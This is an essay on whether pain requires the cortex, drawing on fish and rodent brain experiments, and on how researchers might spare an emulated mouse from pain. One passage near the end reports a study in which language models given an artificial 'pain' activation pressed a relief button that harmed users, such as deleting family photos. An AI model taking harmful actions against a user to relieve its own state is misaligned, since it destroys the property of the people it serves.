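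Simple avoidance of a shock is therefore weak evidence of pain. The goldfish that risked a shock when hungry are more interesting because they weighed two needs against each other, which the spinal rats did not do. Merker thinks feelings evolved for this kind of decision. However, a mechanism could weigh hunger against injury without feeling either, so the experiment does not close the main gap in his argument.

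### Fish that barely react

Rose (2016), in *Pain in fish*, agrees with Key's conclusion but thinks Key neglected the best evidence for it. Fish behave remarkably normally after surgery, for example to implant a radio transmitter. In studies, fish that are hooked or injected with acid also react much less than Rose would expect from an animal in pain. He asks why fish don't act as if they are in pain when they are supposedly able to feel it.

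Rose bases part of his argument on the nerves of fish. Bony fish have the thinly insulated fibres that carry sharp pain in people, but very few of the uninsulated ones, called C fibres, which carry the ache that follows and are the most common nociceptors in mammals. According to Rose, sharks and rays have no nociceptors, yet they also swim away when hooked, and some jump. A trout's struggle on a line is therefore poor evidence that the hook hurts.

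The comparison with sharks is a good argument about hooks, because being held by a line might alarm a fish whether or not it is in pain. The shortage of C fibres is less decisive, since fish might have sharp pain without the lasting ache. It is also not evidence about other kinds of distress, such as whatever a fish may feel when it cannot breathe.

Rose also weakens his argument from calm behaviour by holding that most behaviours used to assess pain in mammals don't distinguish conscious pain from unconscious reactions. If those behaviours are poor evidence that an animal is in pain, their absence cannot be very good evidence that it isn't. A fish may also have fewer ways to protect an injury. Goltz's dog could hold up a sore leg and trot on the other three, but a fish that rests an injured tail can hardly swim.

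### The latest reviews

*Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes* (Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2024) restates the sceptics' case. Its 20 authors include Key, Rose, Stevens and Derbyshire. They support protecting fish welfare but argue that the law should rely on validated measures, not claims about sentience. *Study lists 10 reasons to be skeptical about sentience and pain*, from the Global Seafood Alliance, an industry body, presents their approach as organised scepticism, in which acceptance of any finding depends on its rigour and objectivity.

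Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026), in *Fish welfare in a changing world*, take the other side. They argue that fish do more than react to harm, because injuries also change their later decisions and fish learn which signals predict harm. But they acknowledge that few studies have been repeated in other species or settings. The fisheries scientist Steven Cooke is an author of both reviews. The two groups agree that welfare matters and that the evidence needs more replication, but they disagree about how much it already shows.

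### A fish has a pallium

Fish lack a cortex, but like all vertebrates they have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals most of the pallium develops into layered cortex, while in fish it forms clusters of cells without those layers.

The parts of a fish's pallium are difficult to match to those of a mammal's because the fish pallium bends outwards as the embryo grows, while in most other vertebrates the pallium bends inwards. Salas, Broglio and colleagues (2006), in *Neuropsychology of Learning and Memory in Teleost Fish*, review evidence that the outer side corresponds to the hippocampus and the inner side to the amygdala. Goldfish with damage to the outer side can no longer find a place by its position among several landmarks, much like mammals with a damaged hippocampus. Another part probably corresponds to the neocortex, but anatomists disagree about how closely.

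If Sneddon's zebrafish entered the barren chamber because they were in pain, then pain does not require a layered cortex, and Key is wrong. But this would not show that a brainstem is enough, because the pain might have arisen in the pallium, which could serve the same function as a cortex despite its different structure. Michel takes this view of the pallium in birds.

Rey Planellas and colleagues cite Merker's theory that brainstem structures may be enough for awareness, and note that fish have versions of the parabrachial nucleus, periaqueductal gray and superior colliculus. They also suggest that the pallium could play a central part in fish pain. Fish could suffer under either explanation. For a mouse with a silenced cortex, the first explanation suggests it could still suffer, while the second suggests it could not, because it has lost the use of most of its pallium.

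Evidence that intact fish feel no pain would be more informative about the brainstem's role than evidence that they do. Fish have a version of nearly every upper brainstem structure in Merker's theory, so if they felt no pain, that would be strong evidence against it. His theory predicts that intact fish feel pain, but several of his opponents could accept that too.

### Fish without a forebrain

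Only experiments that remove the pallium can distinguish between these explanations. In most of them, researchers remove a fish's whole telencephalon (the pallium and the structures just beneath it) and leave the thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem in place. These fish are therefore more like the rats that Huston and Borbély studied than like decerebrate rats, which have also lost the thalamus.

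| Test | Result without the telencephalon |
|---|---|
| Fleeing from a net | About as agile as intact fish |
| Escaping a shock that has already begun | Usually normal |
| Heart slows at a light that predicts a shock | Still learned |
| Eye pulls back at a light that predicts a shock | Still learned if the light and shock overlap |
| Approaching or avoiding a single landmark | Normal, and sometimes better |
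| Swimming away before a signalled shock | Learned slowly and performed unreliably |

*Function of forebrain and cerebellum in learning in the teleost Tilapia heudelotii* (1969) gives the fullest account of the last test. It describes four experiments in a tank divided in half by a partition with a hole in it. A light or sound warned each fish of a shock, which it could avoid or cut short by swimming through the hole to the other half.

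Intact fish quickly learned to leave before the shock, as did fish that had lost only their olfactory bulbs. Fish without a forebrain took much longer, and their performance stayed erratic even after long testing. Removing the forebrain from fish that already knew the task made avoidance collapse at once. These fish also had more trials in which they neither avoided the shock nor escaped it, so escape was not always normal straight after surgery. Some improved with further testing, but none became as reliable as the intact fish.

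Removing the main part of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, had a worse effect than removing the forebrain. Some of these fish never avoided the shock and, unlike the fish without a forebrain, did not improve. The researchers concluded that the forebrain assists behaviour that other parts of the brain organise. This fits Merker's general picture of the brain, but it concerns the control of behaviour, not feeling.

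### What the surviving abilities mean

*Non-mammalian models in behavioral neuroscience* describes a theory that avoidance learning has two steps. An animal first learns that a signal predicts something bad, and then that a particular action prevents it. Fish without a forebrain seem to manage the first step, since their hearts still slow at the signal, but they have great difficulty with the second.

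Yoshida and Hirano's *Effects of local anesthesia of the cerebellum on classical fear conditioning* (2010) gives a reason to doubt that these fish are afraid of the light and just don't know what to do about it. The researchers held goldfish still, switched on a green light for about five seconds and ended it with a brief shock, 20 times. As training went on, the hearts of ten untreated fish began to slow when the light came on. The hearts of ten fish with lidocaine in the cerebellum did not, although they reacted normally to the shock itself. Fish given the drug an hour before training learned as usual, because it had worn off.

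The cerebellum also learns simple timed reflexes, such as a blink before a puff of air, and few people take those as signs of feeling. The man with an electrode in his periaqueductal gray reported no increase in fear when his heart slowed more strongly. A goldfish without a forebrain whose heart slows may therefore have learned a bodily response and felt nothing.

This also weakens one argument in the 2026 review. Rey Planellas and colleagues treat learned fear in fish as a sign of anticipation that goes well beyond the brainstem, and say that it depends on the forebrain. Reliable avoidance does depend on the forebrain, but the learned slowing of the heart survives without it.

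Losing reliable avoidance does not show that the fish have stopped feeling pain either. In *Avoidance Response in Goldfish*, Portavella García, Torres Ruiz and Salas García (2004) taught goldfish to avoid a shock and then damaged part of the pallium. Damage to the inner side, the probable counterpart of the amygdala, severely impaired avoidance. Damage to the outer side did so only when there was a gap between the signal and the shock. Salas and colleagues report that losing the inner side alone impairs avoidance as much as losing the whole telencephalon, yet these fish still get better at escaping once a shock begins.

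Fish without a forebrain may therefore avoid shocks badly because they lack an amygdala, rather than because they lack the part most like a cortex. Surgeons try to spare the amygdala when they remove a rat's cortex, and Kolb and Whishaw's decorticate rats quickly learned to avoid a shock. An emulated mouse with only its cortex silenced would be more like those rats than like these fish.

Key uses the same experiments to argue that escape in fish is a reflex, because it continues without the forebrain. This argument holds only if a fish without a forebrain feels nothing, which Merker would dispute. The experiments show that the lower parts of a fish's brain can organise flight and some learning, but both sides already accepted that such behaviour can occur without a cortex.

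The tests were also poorly suited to detecting pain. Nearly all used electric shock, which can act directly on muscles and on nerves that do not signal injury. Rats often still avoid shock after damage that stops them from avoiding formalin. If zebrafish without a pallium were injected with acid and still left a better chamber to get lidocaine, that would be much stronger evidence for the brainstem theory than any result from intact fish. If they did not, researchers would have to check that the fish could still learn where the drug was before counting the result against the theory.

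## Where an intervention in an emulation would have to act

A team with an emulated mouse may have to decide how to spare it pain before anyone knows whether a brainstem can suffer without a cortex. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy, under which we should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, we shouldn't pinch the emulated tail either. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model.

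The principle is clear for an unaltered emulation but much less clear for one with a silenced cortex, because that emulation should be compared with a living mouse whose cortex is silenced, and nobody knows what such a mouse feels.

Sandberg is optimistic about virtual painkillers. According to an article excerpted by MacSurfer, he thinks that if we know enough to create a digital brain that can suffer, we should know enough to bypass its pain centres. But a team could copy a brain cell by cell without understanding what the cells do. His argument also assumes that we know where the pain centres are. Roger had lost nearly all of the areas usually called pain centres, and he still found cold water agonising.

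Leaving pain systems out is difficult for the same reason. It may also remove more than pain, since the parabrachial nucleus carries injury signals and also helps control appetite and breathing.

### What current models contain

The map of the mouse brain is still too incomplete for anyone to copy its brainstem accurately. The most complete working models are of flies. Insects have neither a cortex nor a brainstem like a mammal's, so these models can't show which of the two produces pain, but they can still show how an intervention in a model can go wrong. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a fly model with 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord.

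The largest detailed model of the mouse brain contains only the cortex. The Allen Institute announced it in November 2025 and reports that it has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. A model of the whole mouse brain is still a goal.

Some human-scale models include a brainstem, but a crude one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Lu and colleagues that has 86 billion neurons and was built from scans dividing the brain into cubes 3 mm wide. Neurons in its brainstem and cerebellum receive about 100 synapses each, a tenth as many as those in its cortex. Only its excitatory neurons have long-range connections, so it could not reproduce the Sprague effect, which depends on long inhibitory fibres in the midbrain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses, also starting from scans.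 Scans can't show which individual cells connect, so neither model copies the wiring of a particular person's brain.

The closest thing to an emulated vertebrate brainstem may be a model of a small circuit in larval zebrafish that helps hold the eyes steady. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the circuit's wiring accurately predict its activity. Such models fall far short of emulating a midbrain that can organise flight from a burn.

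A model that contains only cortex raises the reverse question, whether a cortex can suffer without a brainstem. If the brainstem produces pain, the Allen Institute's model feels none, whatever its cortical neurons do. If feedback within the cortex is enough, the model might in principle feel something. If pain depends on an exchange between the thalamus and cortex, the model lacks one of the two structures involved.

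A cortex-only model also has no paw and no spinal cord, so an injury signal reaches it only if somebody adds one. A cautious team could leave that signal out and avoid stimulating the rear of the insula and the neighbouring operculum, where electrical stimulation sometimes causes pain in people.

### Comparing the points of action

The table below assumes a future emulation of a whole adult mouse with a simulated body and spinal cord, and an experiment that burns its paw.

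| Where the team acts | If pain arises in the cortex | If the brainstem can produce pain | What may remain | Cost to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury input | Stops pain from the burn | Stops pain from the burn | Pain that starts in the brain, fear, breathlessness | No response to injury to study |
| Spinal relays | Stops pain from the burn | Stops pain from the burn | As above, plus pain from injuries to the face | Only spinal responses to study |
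| Parabrachial nucleus and periaqueductal gray | Reduces the signal that reaches the cortex | May stop pain, or worsen it by removing natural pain control | Pain by the direct route to the thalamus, some fear | Disturbs defence, appetite and breathing |
| Cortical pain areas | May reduce pain, unless other areas take over | May bring no relief, or make pain worse | Pain, fear, breathlessness | Changes how the mouse learns from pain |
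| Whole cortex | Stops pain | May leave all of it, or make it worse | Any distress the brainstem can produce | No cortical activity, impaired learning |
| Arousal system | Stops pain if it shuts down the cortex | Stops pain only if it also shuts down the part that feels | Distress in a mouse that looks asleep | No waking behaviour |
| Not running the model | Stops everything | Stops everything | Nothing | The whole experiment |

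Blocking the injury input is the safest way to prevent pain from the burn, because it works whether or not subcortical structures are enough for pain. Some people are born with this input blocked. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues studied three families from northern Pakistan in which some members had never felt pain, and traced the condition to a faulty channel that nociceptors need in order to fire. An emulation team could get the same result by holding the model's nociceptors at their resting activity.

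People with lifelong insensitivity to pain can still be distressed. Nicolas Danziger and Jean-Claude Willer described one such woman who had felt pain only once, in a headache that followed her brother's death. So pain can apparently start in the brain without a signal from an injury. An emulated mouse could also fear a strange box or a simulated body that does not respond as its original body did.

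Breathlessness has its own route to the brain. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and his colleagues studied three people who had no working amygdala. One of them showed almost no fear of snakes or of being attacked, but all three panicked when they breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide. If the simulated body sends an emulated brainstem the wrong information about blood gases, the mouse might feel that it is suffocating, even if the team has blocked every injury signal.

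A team should block the injury signal before the burn, because blocking it afterwards may not stop activity the signal has already started. In Minnick and colleagues' fly model, a weak signal from the smell receptors activated a brain region that learns about smells, and about two-thirds of the region's main cells were still active after the signal stopped. When the researchers turned down one set of connections to a more realistic level, the activity died away once the signal stopped.

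### From the spinal cord to the midbrain

Acting on the spinal relays leaves more of the experiment intact, because the paw still pulls away and the team can study both the reflex and the changes inside the cord that follow an injury. With a complete wiring map, the team could trace fibres to find every neuron that sends injury signals from the cord to the brain, which surgeons could not do. The intervention would have to cover neurons in the deeper layers of the cord as well as the few hundred near its surface. The face would need a separate intervention because its nociceptors connect directly to the brainstem.

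Cutting these connections might eventually cause pain. In 1978 Ronald Melzack and John Loeser described people with a complete break in the spinal cord who felt severe pain in parts of the body below the break. In some, the pain persisted after surgeons removed a section of the cord. The brain seems able to produce pain when its normal input disappears. This is unlikely to matter in an emulation that runs for a few seconds, but it might in one that runs for weeks and can change its own connections.

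The parabrachial nucleus is an attractive target because silencing it in mice reduces the response to lasting injuries. Also silencing the periaqueductal gray is riskier, because silencing all of it might remove the mouse's best natural means of suppressing pain. The team would have to choose particular groups of cells, and researchers don't yet know which groups matter for what an animal feels.

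If the cortical position is right, silencing these two structures would leave the direct path from the spinal cord to the thalamus intact. If the brainstem position is right, silencing them might destroy the mechanism of feeling or only cut off the information it receives. In either case, the mouse would no longer be a good model of how a normal animal responds to danger, hunger or lack of air.

### Anaesthesia and stopping the model

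Laboratories already use general anaesthesia to prevent pain in living animals, and a team might want to do the same in an emulation. Many emulations could not respond to an anaesthetic, because the drugs act on receptors and channels that the simplest model neurons lack. In such an emulation, the team would have to add the relevant receptors or imitate the drug's effects on each group of cells.

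Silencing the brainstem site where pentobarbital anesthetizes rats would probably not anesthetize an emulation, just as numbing that site did not anesthetize rats. Even if the team reproduced the drug's wider effects, a supporter of the brainstem position would want to know whether activity had stopped in the midbrain as well as the cortex.

Not running the model is the only option that certainly prevents distress, but some research can continue without it. A team studying withdrawal reflexes could run the spinal cord alone, and one studying how neurons in the paw respond to heat could leave out the brain. A team that needs the whole brain could stop the run shortly after the burn to limit how long any pain lasts.

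Restoring the mouse from a backup removes its memory of the burn and lets the team repeat the experiment on an uninjured animal. But deleting the memory doesn't change whether the mouse suffered during the run, so restoring a backup is not a substitute for an intervention in the emulation.

### Two ways to silence a cortex

In a model, a team can silence the cortex in ways that are impossible in a living animal, and the method they choose might affect what the mouse feels. In the Blue Brain Project's detailed model of rat cortex, researchers silenced chosen neurons directly by holding them at a voltage too low for them to fire. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this reproduced the effect of switching off neurons with light in animals.

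A team could instead cut the fibres that leave the cortex and let its neurons keep firing. The rest of the brain would behave as though the cortex were silent, but the neurons in the cortex would still signal to each other. If feedback within the cortex produces pain, the cortex might go on suffering with no way to move the body. Tononi and Koch's question of whether an island of working brain tissue could feel pain would then matter in practice. It is safer to prevent the neurons from firing or to cut every connection they make, including those with each other.

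Both methods deprive the brainstem of its normal input from the cortex, and losing that input may excite or disinhibit it. In an emulation, the team might be able to avoid this. They could run the emulated mouse while it rests comfortably, record everything the cortex sends to the structures beneath it, and replay that recording while the cortex itself is silent. The brainstem would then receive a calm animal's cortical signals during the burn.

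The replay would not respond to anything the brainstem did, which could be a serious limitation. Minnick and colleagues tried something similar in their fly, which reached 95% of the smells placed in its arenas with its senses working, but 2% when they switched its senses off and replayed its own leg commands. A recorded cortex might prevent sudden disinhibition for a few seconds but fit the mouse's situation less and less as it starts to run from the heat.

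### A worked example

A team can compare these options by estimating how much distress each would leave. The figures below are only illustrative and use a scale from 0 (no distress) to 1 (the distress the burn would cause with no intervention).

Suppose the team plans to silence the whole cortex. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this removes all the distress, a 20% chance that it removes none, and a 10% chance that it removes half. The team calculates the expected residue by multiplying each probability by the distress that would remain and adding the results.

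| What silencing the cortex does | Probability | Distress left | Contribution | Distress left with disinhibition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all distress | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes none | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Removes half | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Expected residue | | | 0.25 | | 0.35 |

The team expects a quarter of the original distress to remain. But if the brainstem can suffer by itself, losing the cortex might also make its suffering worse through disinhibition. If distress in that case rises from 1 to 1.5 times the original level, the expected remaining distress rises from 0.25 to 0.35 of the original.

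If blocking the injury input left 20% of the distress, perhaps because the mouse is still afraid, it would already work better than silencing the cortex, which leaves 25%, or 35% with disinhibition. If the two effects multiply, doing both would leave 5% (0.2 × 0.25), or 7% (0.2 × 0.35) with disinhibition.

The effects may not multiply. Bard's cats flew into a rage at a light touch after losing much of the forebrain, so disinhibition might cause distress even when nothing has injured the animal. Suppose the extra 0.5 comes from silencing the cortex itself and does not depend on the burn. Blocking the injury input would then reduce the original distress to 0.2 but leave the extra 0.5, for a total of 0.7 in the case where the brainstem suffers. The expected residue after both interventions would be

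(0.2 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.15.

This is about twice the earlier estimate but lower than the 0.20 from blocking the input alone. If the extra distress were greater than 0.75, adding cortical silencing would do more harm than good on average.

Experiments also give reasons to doubt the assumption. Minnick and colleagues silenced types of neuron in their fly model separately and then together. Adding up the separate effects of the three most connected types predicted that 46% of the cells in the learning region would stay active, but only 25% did. Multiplying the effects gives nearly the same prediction. Silencing the types together therefore had a larger effect than expected, while in mice, losing both parts of the anterior cingulate cortex had a smaller effect than expected.

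The result also depends heavily on what the team silences. Roger's case would make it hard to defend a 70% chance that silencing only the insula and anterior cingulate cortex removes all distress. If there is instead a 20% chance that it removes all distress, a 30% chance that it removes half and a 50% chance that it removes none, the expected residue is 0.65. Disinhibition of the same size as before would raise the residue to 0.9, so the intervention would reduce expected distress by only 10%.

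An average can also hide the outcome that matters most. In the example, the average residue is 0.35, but the mouse feels either no pain, half the normal amount, or one and a half times the normal amount, depending on which theory of pain is true. Repeating the experiment does not average out these outcomes, because the same theory is true in every run. If the team burns the mouse 1,000 times, there is a 20% chance that the burns cause as much distress as 1,500 burns with no protection.

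### Comparing the brainstem before and after

The most direct check is to measure how silencing the cortex affects the structures beneath it. The obvious way to do this is to burn the mouse with its cortex working, burn it again with its cortex silenced, and compare how those structures respond. But the first burn would happen without the protection of silencing, which the team wanted to avoid.

A better procedure starts without any injury. The team saves the state of a resting emulated mouse and runs it twice, once with the cortex silenced. If the parabrachial nucleus or the parts of the periaqueductal gray that drive flight are more active in the silenced run, disinhibition may already be happening, and the team should stop. If not, it can repeat the comparison with a light touch and then with gentle warmth. If the brainstem responds much more strongly to warmth when the cortex is silenced,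 that would be a warning against going on to a burn.

Total activity isn't enough for this check, because a rise could mean that the brain is blocking pain or producing more of it. The team needs to compare each type of cell separately, but nobody knows what many cell types in the mouse do.

A model can also fail to show disinhibition that would happen in a real animal. In Minnick and colleagues' fly model, neurons are silent unless something drives them. When the researchers activated regions of mostly inhibitory cells, nothing happened elsewhere, because there was no activity to reduce. Removing inhibition from a silent brain would have no visible effect either. Once the researchers gave every neuron some background input, the suppressive effects of some cells appeared. A mouse model would therefore need realistic background activity before an unchanged brainstem could be taken as evidence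 that an intervention hadn't disinhibited it.

Mistakes about which cells inhibit others are another danger. The fly's learning region contains a large neuron that inhibits the cells around it, but the software that predicts neurons' chemical messengers had labelled it as excitatory. When Minnick and colleagues silenced this neuron in the model, the share of active cells fell from 68% to 61%, whereas silencing it in a real fly should raise the share. A similar mistake in an emulation of a mouse's midbrain could make an intervention that worsens pain look like a painkiller.

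The team should therefore repeat the comparison with different plausible values for whatever it could not measure. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that this kind of exploration is difficult in models that simulate a whole hemisphere neuron by neuron, because they are complex and require a lot of resources. If the team has moved on to harmful stimuli, each repetition also adds a run in which the mouse might suffer.

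### Testing what the mouse learns

Since reflexes are poor evidence of either pain or relief, the team should also test whether the mouse learns to avoid the place where the burn happened.

This test is informative only if the model can learn. Eon's fly cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). It would therefore return to a harmful place however bad the experience had been. Minnick and colleagues' fly can learn because they added a rule that weakens certain connections in the presence of dopamine. The rule changed the fly's response to a smell from approach to avoidance.

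Their results also show why the test needs a control. Before they adjusted the fly's smell circuits, training it on one smell weakened its response to both that smell and a different one by the same amount. A researcher who tested only the trained smell would have thought the fly had learned something specific to that smell. With a mouse, the team should check that it avoids the place where it was burned and not every place it has visited.

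If a mouse does not avoid the compartment where it was burned, the team could check that it can still learn by rewarding it with food in one compartment while its cortex is silent. If it learns where the food was but not where the burn was, that is better evidence of relief, though not conclusive, since different parts of the brain may handle the two kinds of learning.

The team could also silence the cortex during the burn and restore it before the mouse chooses where to go. If the mouse then avoids the compartment, some part of the brain still working during the burn must have recorded that the compartment was bad. Avoidance would be a strong reason to doubt the intervention, although even a spinal cord can learn to prevent a shock. A mouse that walks back in might have felt nothing, or it might have suffered without storing a memory that its cortex could use.

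If virtual morphine has no effect on an emulated mouse with a silenced cortex, the team can't conclude that there was no pain to relieve. Silencing the cortex may have blocked the route by which the drug acts, as decerebration may have done in rats.

### Paralysis is not relief

In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him with curare, a drug that blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. He was awake throughout and later described what had happened, but he could not move and needed help to breathe, so anyone watching might have thought he was unconscious.

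In 1990, Robert Banzett and colleagues studied breathlessness in paralysed volunteers. A ventilator breathed for them while the researchers raised the carbon dioxide in their blood. The volunteers felt a strong hunger for air although their breathing muscles could not move. An emulated mouse could likewise be in serious distress while its simulated body lies still.

Silencing the cortex might cause something similar by disrupting the control of movement. A gap in the model might too. In Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly, neurons that detect an approaching object made the main escape neuron fire about 45 times a second. The motor neuron that powers the jump stayed silent because the wiring map left out the link between the two, which is largely electrical in a real fly. When the researchers added a substitute connection, the motor neuron responded. Someone who looked only at the muscles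 would have concluded that the fly was not trying to escape.

The simulated body may also be unable to show a reaction. The fly's legs could only step forwards, so the researchers could not tell whether a command to walk backwards would have worked. A simulated mouse can't grimace without facial muscles or squeal without a model of the throat.

For these reasons, the team should look for commands to flee, cry or guard the paw inside the brain, before they reach the body. It should also trigger these movements directly to confirm that the mouse can still make them. If the midbrain is sending strong commands to escape but the body isn't moving, the team has paralysed the mouse and may not have relieved its pain.

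A lack of escape commands in the midbrain does not show that a mouse is free of fear or pain. The mouse may be frozen with fear, or in pain that it cannot express through movement. The lack of these commands is reassuring only alongside the other checks.

### Why full access is not enough

*The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes simulations of a brain in a body as fully accessible, meaning that researchers can observe and change any part of them. No laboratory has such access to a living mouse. In a simulation, a team could record every spike in the brainstem during a burn and know exactly which cells its intervention had affected.

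Two scientists could study this complete record and still disagree about whether the mouse suffered. Suppose the cortex is silent while the periaqueductal gray is highly active and driving an escape. A supporter of Merker would conclude that the mouse is in pain, while a supporter of the cortical position would conclude that it is reacting unconsciously. They would agree about what every cell in the model did but disagree about which activity is felt, because the recording doesn't show that.

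A good match to the mouse's behaviour also doesn't prove that the model has the right mechanism, because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity. Even if the team's emulated mouse squeals and limps just as a real one does, it may still differ in whatever causes pain in a real mouse.

Copying the mechanism may not be enough to produce feeling. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, while a duplicate would have the same relevant physical properties and causes. If feeling depends on those physical properties, even a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer might feel nothing. The opposite view is that feeling depends on the pattern of activity, whatever it runs on. Inspecting the pattern more closely can't show which view is right.

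*Is AI Conscious, and Can It Feel Pain?* (Batat, 2026) describes a study in which researchers found a pattern of activity that appears when language models process text about pain. They then added the pattern artificially and offered the models a "relief" button that also did harm, such as deleting a user's family photos. The models almost never pressed the button without the added pattern, but pressed it up to 70.8% of the time with it. Although the researchers could read the internal state and use it to control the models' behaviour, Batat doubts that the models felt anything, because they had learned the concept of pain from human writing.

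That objection is weaker for an emulated mouse, whose squeals would come from circuits copied from an animal, not from text about pain. However, someone who thinks pain requires the cortex could say that those circuits produce squealing without feeling in a real mouse too.

Sandberg suggests in Live Science that we may learn more once there is a human emulation we can ask. If it said that a burn still hurt after researchers had silenced its insula, that would be useful evidence that the insula is not necessary, just as Roger's ratings were. But an accurate emulation copies the causes of speech, so it would say whatever the original person would have said, and would report pain whether or not it felt any. It also could not answer at all once researchers had silenced its whole cortex.
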